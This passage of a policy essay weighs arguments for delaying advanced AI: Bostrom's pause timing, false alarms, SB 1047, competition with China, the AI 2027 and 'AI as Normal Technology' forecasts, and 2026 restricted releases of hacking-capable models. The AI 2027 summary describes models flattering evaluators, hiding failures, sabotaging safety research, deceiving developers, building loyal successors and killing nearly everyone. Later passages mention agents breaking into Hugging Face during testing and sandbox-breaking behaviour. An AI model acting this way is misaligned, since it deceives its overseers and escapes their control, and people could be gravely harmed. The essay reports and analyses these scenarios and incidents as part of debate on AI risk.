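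Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have a superintelligent one, they can test it and use it to help with safety research, so he expects safety work to progress rapidly at first and then bring diminishing returns. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This plan requires developers to keep control of the finished system while they study it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they would already have lost control by then.

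In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for what it leaves out. It counts only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number who might live later. It also counts years of life and their quality rather than what people say they want, and Häggström doubts that many would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a decision of this size needs the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom does not discuss.

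Bostrom says that he has left future generations for later work and that his results do not support any particular policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Häggström says that considering only living people gives Bostrom a kind of deniability, because he can tell critics that he was only calculating where one perspective leads, not recommending anything. The objection about consent is the hardest to answer. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people, so no date would suit everyone. His simplest model also compares only averages, which means that killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would roughly break even.

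### False alarms

Under the cost-loss rule, which is standard in weather forecasting, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost for $2,000, and a frost would destroy $50,000 worth of fruit. She should protect it whenever the chance of frost is above 4%. If the chance is 5% every time, she is right to take the precaution every time, even though on average 19 out of 20 will prove unnecessary.

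A disaster that does not happen is therefore weak evidence that a warning was mistaken, which is one reason people still disagree about whether GPT-2 was a false alarm. The delay calculation applies the same rule to lives instead of dollars. It also shows that the case for a precaution depends on how much danger it removes. If a year's delay removed only a tenth of the danger, the danger would have to be 3.7% rather than 0.37% to justify the delay.

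False alarms can still do damage. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Bostrom expects something similar with AI. If people pause too early and decide the pause was pointless, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If they ignore a call for a pause and nothing bad happens, they may stop listening to the people who made it.

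The harm from a false alarm grows with the size of the later disaster that people might ignore. Suppose one false alarm makes people 5% less likely to act on a later warning, and there is a 10% chance that the later danger is real and would kill everyone if they ignored it. The false alarm then adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, which outweighs the benefit of a precaution that barely passed the 0.37-point test. People who fear extinction most therefore have the strongest reason to warn rarely and to say what would prove them wrong. They also have a problem that tornado forecasters do not, because it may be impossible to tell whether a precaution prevented a disaster or was never needed.

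### When any probability is enough

The cost-loss rule stops being useful when the loss is big enough. Any cost divided by an enormous loss is close to zero, so almost any probability would justify almost any sacrifice. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" was worth at least 100 million lives. If 10¹⁶ people might live in the future, lowering the risk by one in 10⁸ saves 10⁸ of them on average. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking this literally.

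He was right to be uneasy, because the same reasoning can support stopping AI, on the tiny chance that this saves humanity, or building it, on the tiny chance that it saves humanity from an asteroid. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to say which is larger, so the conclusion depends on which story a person thought of first.

Leaving out future generations does not completely solve the problem. At $10 million a life, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A rule that cost $1 billion a year would be worth having if each year it lowered the risk of extinction by about one in 3.4 million. Few people could say whether a given rule does that, so this kind of calculation would justify nearly every proposed safety rule.

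Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* offers a partial answer. It agrees that arguments from the far future prove too much, since those arguments would require people today to make extreme sacrifices that no democratic government could impose. It argues that governments should instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. This works when a risk is around 1% and the precaution has a plausible way of reducing it. Most people who warn about AI put the risk at least that high, as Huw Price also said in reply to this objection. A critic who thinks the true figure is one in a million can still fairly object that the argument rests entirely on the size of the disaster.

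### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to requiring safety precautions from developers of the most expensive AI models. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced that February, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and to versions of them that cost more than $10 million to adapt. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers would have had to set up a safety programme before training a model and assess its risks before using or releasing it, and outside auditors would have checked their work. Developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely, but they would not have had to wait for a licence. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the definition of a covered model.

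Opponents said the bill would drive AI development away. In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature, said they duplicated federal work, and predicted that they would stifle American progress. It cited McKinsey's forecast of what generative AI could add to the economy, but the forecast did not estimate how much of that the bill would have prevented. ThePrint reported that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, and that OpenAI objected to an uncertain legal environment. Some Democrats also opposed the bill. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they wrote that it still had "substantial problems" after the Assembly amended it.

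Supporters thought the burden was small. In July 2024, Anthropic told legislators that it had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches, and that such policies were a "reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model. In its August letter, Anthropic (2024) cautiously supported the amended bill but still found parts of it concerning or ambiguous. Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* describes most of the bill as a duty to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

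The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and worried about holding back innovation. He did not estimate what compliance would cost. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting.

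Newsom accepted that there was a problem to solve, and wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His point about small models was reasonable, but it supported a broader law rather than no law. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a compute threshold. According to the California State Assembly, legislators had responded to opponents' concerns by dropping the bill's requirement for independent audits and raising the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

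Official estimates of the cost of AI rules do not settle the question that SB 1047 raised. California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated in January that a proposed commission to oversee advanced AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid for by fees and penalties. It said the effect on companies' investment and tax payments was uncertain. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complied. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, put the cost to a small business at up to €400,000. Much of the difference comes from whether the business already has a quality management system or must build one.

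None of these figures measures what a developer of the largest models spends on safety rules. A company that has paid $100 million for computing could afford even $5 million a year for audits and paperwork. The larger costs would come from lawsuits and postponed releases, which are much harder to predict. OpenAI's complaint about legal uncertainty was therefore more serious than a complaint about paperwork would have been, but OpenAI would have needed a figure to show that the bill's costs exceeded its benefits.

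### Falling behind China

According to the argument from competition, even an inexpensive rule is dangerous if it causes a small delay that a rival does not face. Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, quotes a Financial Times report from early 2026 that the White House wanted Utah to drop a proposed AI law. An official objected that the proposal resembled SB 53, which critics accused of burdening American companies with bureaucracy as they competed with China. Mowshowitz replies that SB 53 is so mild that even David Sacks had considered it as a possible national standard. If Utah's law did duplicate SB 53, complying with both would cost companies little more than complying with one.

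For the argument to succeed against a rule, the rule must slow American companies enough to matter, Chinese companies must be close enough to take advantage, and the result must be worse than the danger the rule prevents. A duty to publish a safety plan probably would not slow American companies enough. A halt of several years in the United States alone would probably meet the first two conditions, which is why most serious proposals for a long halt include China. China also regulates its own companies, and since 2023 it has required providers of many public chatbots to complete a government security assessment and register their algorithms.

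People who hold the runaway-capability position also reply that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, the country that builds one first won't control it either, and so gains nothing by winning the race. The argument from competition is much stronger for someone who mainly fears a hostile government with a powerful and obedient AI.

Both governments can use the argument, and when both do, neither slows down, even if both would prefer to. Bostrom suggests two limited ways around this. A developer that is clearly ahead could pause development to work on safety and resume before anyone overtook it, although he thinks current leads are only a few months. Or, if American and Chinese developers were level, the two governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. He warns that one side might cheat,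 or accuse the other of cheating and start a conflict.

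## 2025: two opposed forecasts, AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The drawbacks of a delay, and the need for one, depend on how quickly AI will change the world. In April 2025 two groups published opposing forecasts within two weeks of each other. "AI 2027", by a small forecasting organisation called the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which people lose control of AI by the end of 2027. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's effects will take decades. These are the fullest statements of the runaway-capability and premature-alarm positions. Unlike the open letters of 2023, both contain predictions that events could prove wrong.

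### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a scenario that correctly anticipated models that reason step by step and export controls on AI chips. The team ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people before publishing.

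OpenBrain's strategy is to use AI to speed up AI research, and the AI Futures Project measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the scenario | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code well under close management | 1.5 |
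| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human coders, faster and cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Leaves most of the company's researchers with nothing useful to add | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms every human at AI research | 50 |

AI 2027 describes an extreme scenario, but it accounts for bottlenecks in research. The multiplier grows much more slowly than the workforce. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Research goes only four times faster, because coding is one part of research and experiments still need computing time. The multiplier also applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times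 faster.

Meanwhile OpenBrain gradually loses the ability to tell what goals its systems have. Training rewards Agent-3 for results that look good to its evaluators, so it learns to flatter them and to hide failures. Agent-4 goes further and works against the company. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, a sign that Agent-4 has been deliberately sabotaging it. By then China has stolen Agent-2 and is two months behind. In October 2027 someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

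The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain, and by December 2027 Agent-5 is superintelligent. It wins the government's trust through ordinary lobbying and good advice. Robot factories multiply, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down, researchers confirm that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, and the company builds a more transparent system that stays under control, though a handful of people hold enormous power. The AI Futures Project wrote this ending to show how humans might keep control and doesn't recommend it as a plan.

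### What sets the date

To forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, the AI Futures Project extended a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, then added time for the difference between test problems and real work. The date depends on how fast that length doubles, whether the doubling time shrinks, and how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a top engineer.

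For each later milestone, AI 2027 estimates how long people would take to reach it without AI, then divides by the speed-up from AI. If people would need ten years and AI makes research 25 times faster, the step takes less than five months. Nearly everything after March 2027 therefore depends on the speed-up, which is the least certain number in the forecast. The forecast describes a version of the feedback loop in which each doubling comes sooner than the last.

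Many readers took the title as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, the authors wrote that 2027 was the single most likely year when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2029. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, said the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 the team revised its model, which moved the median back by another 18 months.

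The note was a fair correction, but the authors had chosen the title, and most people remember the title. AI 2027 also says that the changes it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, they would take until the end of 2031, and governments would have much longer to notice and react.

### Four stages, each with a speed limit

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations adapt to it. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models were the invention, AI code editors are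 the products, and adoption is under way among some individuals, who already make simple apps with them. Diffusion, in which software becomes extremely personal, has hardly begun.

Mistakes in medicine, insurance and criminal justice can do serious harm, so AI spreads particularly slowly there. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the medical software company Epic, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection. Hospitals that have seen a tool fail like this will want long trials of the next one.

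More generally, Narayanan and Kapoor think much valuable knowledge is slow to acquire because getting it puts people at risk. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours of self-play, because its blunders had no consequences. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took two decades because each round could injure people. To find out whether a drug or an economic policy works, an AI would have to try it on people, and societies will limit how fast such trials can go. Even where safety isn't an issue, organisations are slow to change. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings around it.

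"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but denies that capability must turn into power over the world. Developers and customers can audit a system, limit its access to what a task requires, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading when markets crash. On this view, people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of giving it the right objectives. If a shop robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible started stealing them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A system that behaves well until it has power is harder to deal with, but the paper calls deception an engineering problem and predicts that AI will help detect it.

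"AI as Normal Technology" recommends policies that build resilience, meaning preparation that limits damage wherever it comes from. Examples include early-warning systems, better security for critical infrastructure, protection for whistleblowers and required reports of accidents. The paper rejects what it calls nonproliferation, restricting who can have powerful AI, because the knowledge is already widespread and restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. It acknowledges that open models and strong competition make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. It recommends cautiously promoting open models and competition while being ready to change course.

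### Six objections

The AI Futures Project replied in the summer of 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group disputes six claims that it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control without alignment is enough, that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside, and that nobody needs to prepare for distant risks.

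On the first point, the authors say that the pace of adoption depends more on bold users than on cautious ones. Hospitals may reject a sepsis tool, but a survey found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without asking permission. Figures like this show that people can adopt AI without their institutions' approval, but they don't measure how much those people's work changed. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is still practising medicine in much the same way.

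The AI Futures Project's better point is that its scenario requires AI companies to use their own models for research, which they can do without waiting for regulators, hospital boards or slow-moving customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about sepsis tools and factories is hardly relevant to this. Their main response in the original essay is that AI development already relies heavily on AI, so automation will probably keep increasing gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but automation can increase smoothly and still very quickly.

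The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. LeCun uses the same comparison to argue that current AI lacks something important. The AI Futures Project uses it to argue that the 20 years in the car example were not inevitable, since a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far fewer trials. This weakens the car example more than the general argument. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years still takes ten years, however efficient the learner, unless researchers can use something easier to measure as a substitute for heart attacks.

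Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they thought humans were already close to the limit in both. The reply is that people have repeatedly mistaken the best performance so far for the limit. In 1980, an observer might have thought television pundits were as good as forecasters could get, but superforecasters later beat them.

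In their argument about control, the authors compare ordinary cybersecurity with espionage. A good password stops a common criminal but not a determined intelligence agency, and intelligence agencies also worry about whether their staff are loyal. The authors expect limits on access to work while AI is about as capable as people, then to fail. The argument assumes that AI will become more capable than people, so it cannot persuade someone who doubts that. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on audits and monitoring, which require the auditor to understand what the system is doing.

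Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero, which research could reveal. They do not consider nuclear war speculative in this sense. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and that in early March 2020 many people treated a global pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. The pandemic example is a good answer to anyone who would wait for proof, but Narayanan and Kapoor never say to ignore the risk, and they want to fund research into it. They object instead to restricting people's freedom on the basis of probabilities that nobody can ground in past cases or a reliable model. That objection would rule out most of the calculations that weigh a year's delay against a percentage risk of extinction.

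The last objection is partly that Narayanan and Kapoor never give dates. They answered it in their newsletter. A reader of *AI as Normal Technology* quotes them saying that scenario forecasting "is only a meaningful activity within their worldview". That explains why they wrote no rival scenario, but they should still say what would change their minds. In their September 2025 guide to the essay, they also told readers who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might have misunderstood the thesis, which doesn't depend on how good any one model is. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute it. That is consistent, but it leaves AI's effects on the world as the only test, and those arrive slowly whether or not the thesis is right.

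In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a system roughly as capable as people at everything, and that such a system, if it arrived soon, would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, that companies should accept more transparency and auditing, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagree mainly about whether a system that capable is coming soon and how much governments should do before they know.

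### Reading METR's curve

The trend behind *AI 2027* comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks that take from seconds to many hours, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

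METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. When the AI Futures Project wrote its scenario, METR's figures showed the horizon doubling every four months since 2024. In METR's January table, the doubling time was 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in May that the horizon at an 80% success rate was doubling every 4.2 months.

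Progress has therefore been fast, but the scenario required it to keep accelerating. In the scenario, AI succeeds 80% of the time by March 2027 on tasks that take a person years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, seven doublings above the 16 hours METR estimated for Mythos Preview in March 2026. Seven doublings from that date would end around November 2027 at 89 days each, or July 2028 at four months each. Those dates are for a 50% success rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, and a similar gap would add another seven to nine months. The dates could be earlier because 16 hours is a minimum, but at a steady doubling rate AI would still reach this milestone at least a year later than in the scenario.

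Nobody can yet tell whether they are getting shorter, because METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A more basic limit is that the tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers a computer can check, whereas an engineer's job involves vague requests, old code and other people. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had saved them time. METR reported in 2026 that newer tools probably speed programmers up, but that it could no longer measure the effect properly because many programmers refused to work without AI.

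### How AI 2027 has done

Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They judged that measurable quantities were progressing at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. If the whole scenario ran at that slower pace from April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 and superintelligence around May 2029. They were grading their own work, but the unflattering result makes their assessment more believable. In April 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier again and estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

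One of AI 2027's incorrect forecasts was that coding agents would score 85% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark by mid-2025. The best models scored about 75% that August. This miss matters less than it seems, because some of the benchmark's tests were faulty. OpenAI later audited the problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that never cheated would have struggled to score much above 84%.

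Some of the scenario's predictions about AI companies and governments were too slow. It gave OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue for 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August, and in September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion. Revenue for the full year will be lower than these annualised rates, but the prediction looks about right or too low. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview as dangerous, a step OpenBrain first takes with a model in January 2027.

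AI 2027's prediction about China failed. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise AI research and merge its companies' efforts in mid-2026, but Xiaomi and DeepSeek were still releasing competing models that September. The error matters to the plot because the theft of Agent-2 and the two-month gap persuade the committee to continue.

In "AI 2027", AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 and twice as fast by the end of that year. This speedup is the most important quantity in the scenario and the hardest to check. Companies publish figures on how much of their code and research AI does, but those figures don't measure how much faster the research goes. AI could write 80% of a company's code and speed up its research only slightly if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

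### How normal technology has done

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic predictions have mostly held up. When they wrote, the best survey showed that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use by firms has since grown steadily but not explosively. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in August 2026. At that rate it would take almost ten years to reach 80%, although new technologies usually spread faster once they are fairly common.

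Larger firms are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. The history of electricity would lead one to expect this gap between adopting a tool and benefiting from it.

Software is the best test, because programmers adopted AI early and face few safety rules. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. More code evidently does not produce proportionately more software that people want. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users. But software that companies write for their own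 use, including AI research code, may not appear in public release figures, so this finding is weak evidence about OpenBrain's strategy.

Employment data fit the normal-technology view less well. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not find mass unemployment, but they do find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. This does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had allowed for large job losses in particular occupations, but the effects on young workers have come sooner than a process measured in decades would suggest.

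Later evidence weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that giving to charity is a poor test of persuading people to harm themselves, since people often give voluntarily. The result doesn't contradict their prediction as worded, but it casts doubt on their reason for it, that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion.

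*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will never be meaningfully better at forecasting than teams of trained people with simple tools. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, and projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models that only matched superforecasters would not refute the prediction. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already wrong or soon to be, but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market of 2035.

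*AI as Normal Technology* argues less convincingly about safety than about economics, and slow adoption by firms does nothing to support its safety argument. A 2026 paper by the same researchers, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), acknowledges this and explains that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and the researchers now expect a rough transition for hospitals, schools and power grids. They still prefer resilience to restrictions, because they think restrictions delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. But they accept that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run".

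Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the US government has done little to build the resilience they recommend. Building it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, while an emergency order aimed at a few companies is much easier to issue. Resilience may still be the right policy, but it depends on unusually competent government, so its supporters cannot assume that it will be in place when a dangerous capability arrives.

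### Predictions that have not come due

*AI 2027* made two smaller predictions for the end of 2026: a 30% rise in the stock market over the year and a protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington. Its most important predictions are for 2027: a superhuman coder in March, a fiftyfold speed-up in September and superintelligence in December. If March passes without a superhuman coder, the scenario's date will have been wrong, but that won't refute the runaway-capability position. Lifland already expected one around 2030 when the scenario was published. A better test of the position is whether AI companies' research accelerates as they automate more of it. If AI did most of the research for a year or two without any clear acceleration, the feedback loop would be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

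Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI's economic effects will take decades. This can't be confirmed for a long time, but a sudden jump in productivity across many industries would be strong evidence against it. Their claim about control could be proved wrong sooner. It relies on organisations testing a system on minor tasks before trusting it with serious ones, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them.

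## 2026: developers restrict their strongest models

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided that a new model was too good at hacking to release to everyone at once. The access-control position had been mostly a proposal since OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019, but the three companies now used it to decide who could buy the most capable software on the market.

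### Who could use what

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. The independent developer Willison (2026) wrote that day that it was a general-purpose model, and that Anthropic was restricting it to give the software industry time to prepare for its skill at finding security flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven named launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June it added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*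 (2026).

A week later Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with filters against misuse, while vetted users got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. In the version released in November, if someone asks Fable to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) or to help with most kinds of biology research, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

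OpenAI already ran a programme called Daybreak, which gives approved security workers models that refuse fewer of their requests. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Days later it split Daybreak into two tiers, announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins, and Daybreak Red is for specialists who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, only a handful of partners got its most advanced hacking abilities, as Fortune (2026) reported.

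Google's restriction was the shortest. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon for selected cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations and forbids them to share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google opened Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers about two weeks later.

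| Model | First restricted | Who had full access at first | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations | Vetted organisations and individuals can use its successor, Mythos 5.2. Anyone can pay for Fable 5.2, with filters |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | A handful of partners | Daybreak Red customers get fewer refusals. Other users get the standard safeguards, with a few exceptions |
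| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Selected security partners | On sale to paying users since mid-October |

Anthropic has widened its vetted group considerably since October. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October, sets out three tiers. Individuals, including bug hunters and volunteers who maintain free software, can apply for the lowest tier with a photo ID and a paid account. Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. Organisations that test security by attacking it can apply for the middle tier, with up to 75 approved users each. The highest tier covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

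OpenAI has also added a stricter level of access. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity, to a small group within Daybreak Red, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said all Daybreak Red customers would get the model within weeks, but at the end of November it still required a separate approval for it.

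Help Net Security reports that, while training the 5.2 models, Anthropic also limited their gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. This limit applies to all users and responds to the runaway-capability position, since vetting users would not prevent an intelligence explosion. The step was modest, because Anthropic says the new models are still about as good at these skills as Opus 5.5, which was already on sale.

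### The evidence about hacking

The most independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 runs and the earlier GPT-5.5 in 2, though AISI counted 3 for GPT-5.5.

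Ten runs are too few to measure progress precisely. A model that succeeds half the time would complete three or fewer of ten runs about one time in six, so some of the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. The rise matters less than the fact that a model finished at all. AISI's network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the result is better evidence about a small, poorly protected company than about a bank.

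In late 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long an expert would take, was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 the newest models had exceeded that trend. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November on contests in which players break into deliberately flawed programs.

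Flaws found in real software are harder to dismiss than test scores. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. They also developed exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch. A criminal gang could easily afford that price, which is less than $1,300 per flaw. The GPT-6 Cyber figures come from OpenAI, but Mozilla confirmed the severity of the Firefox flaws, and the developers who maintain Linux can check the Linux flaws.

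### Novices in a laboratory

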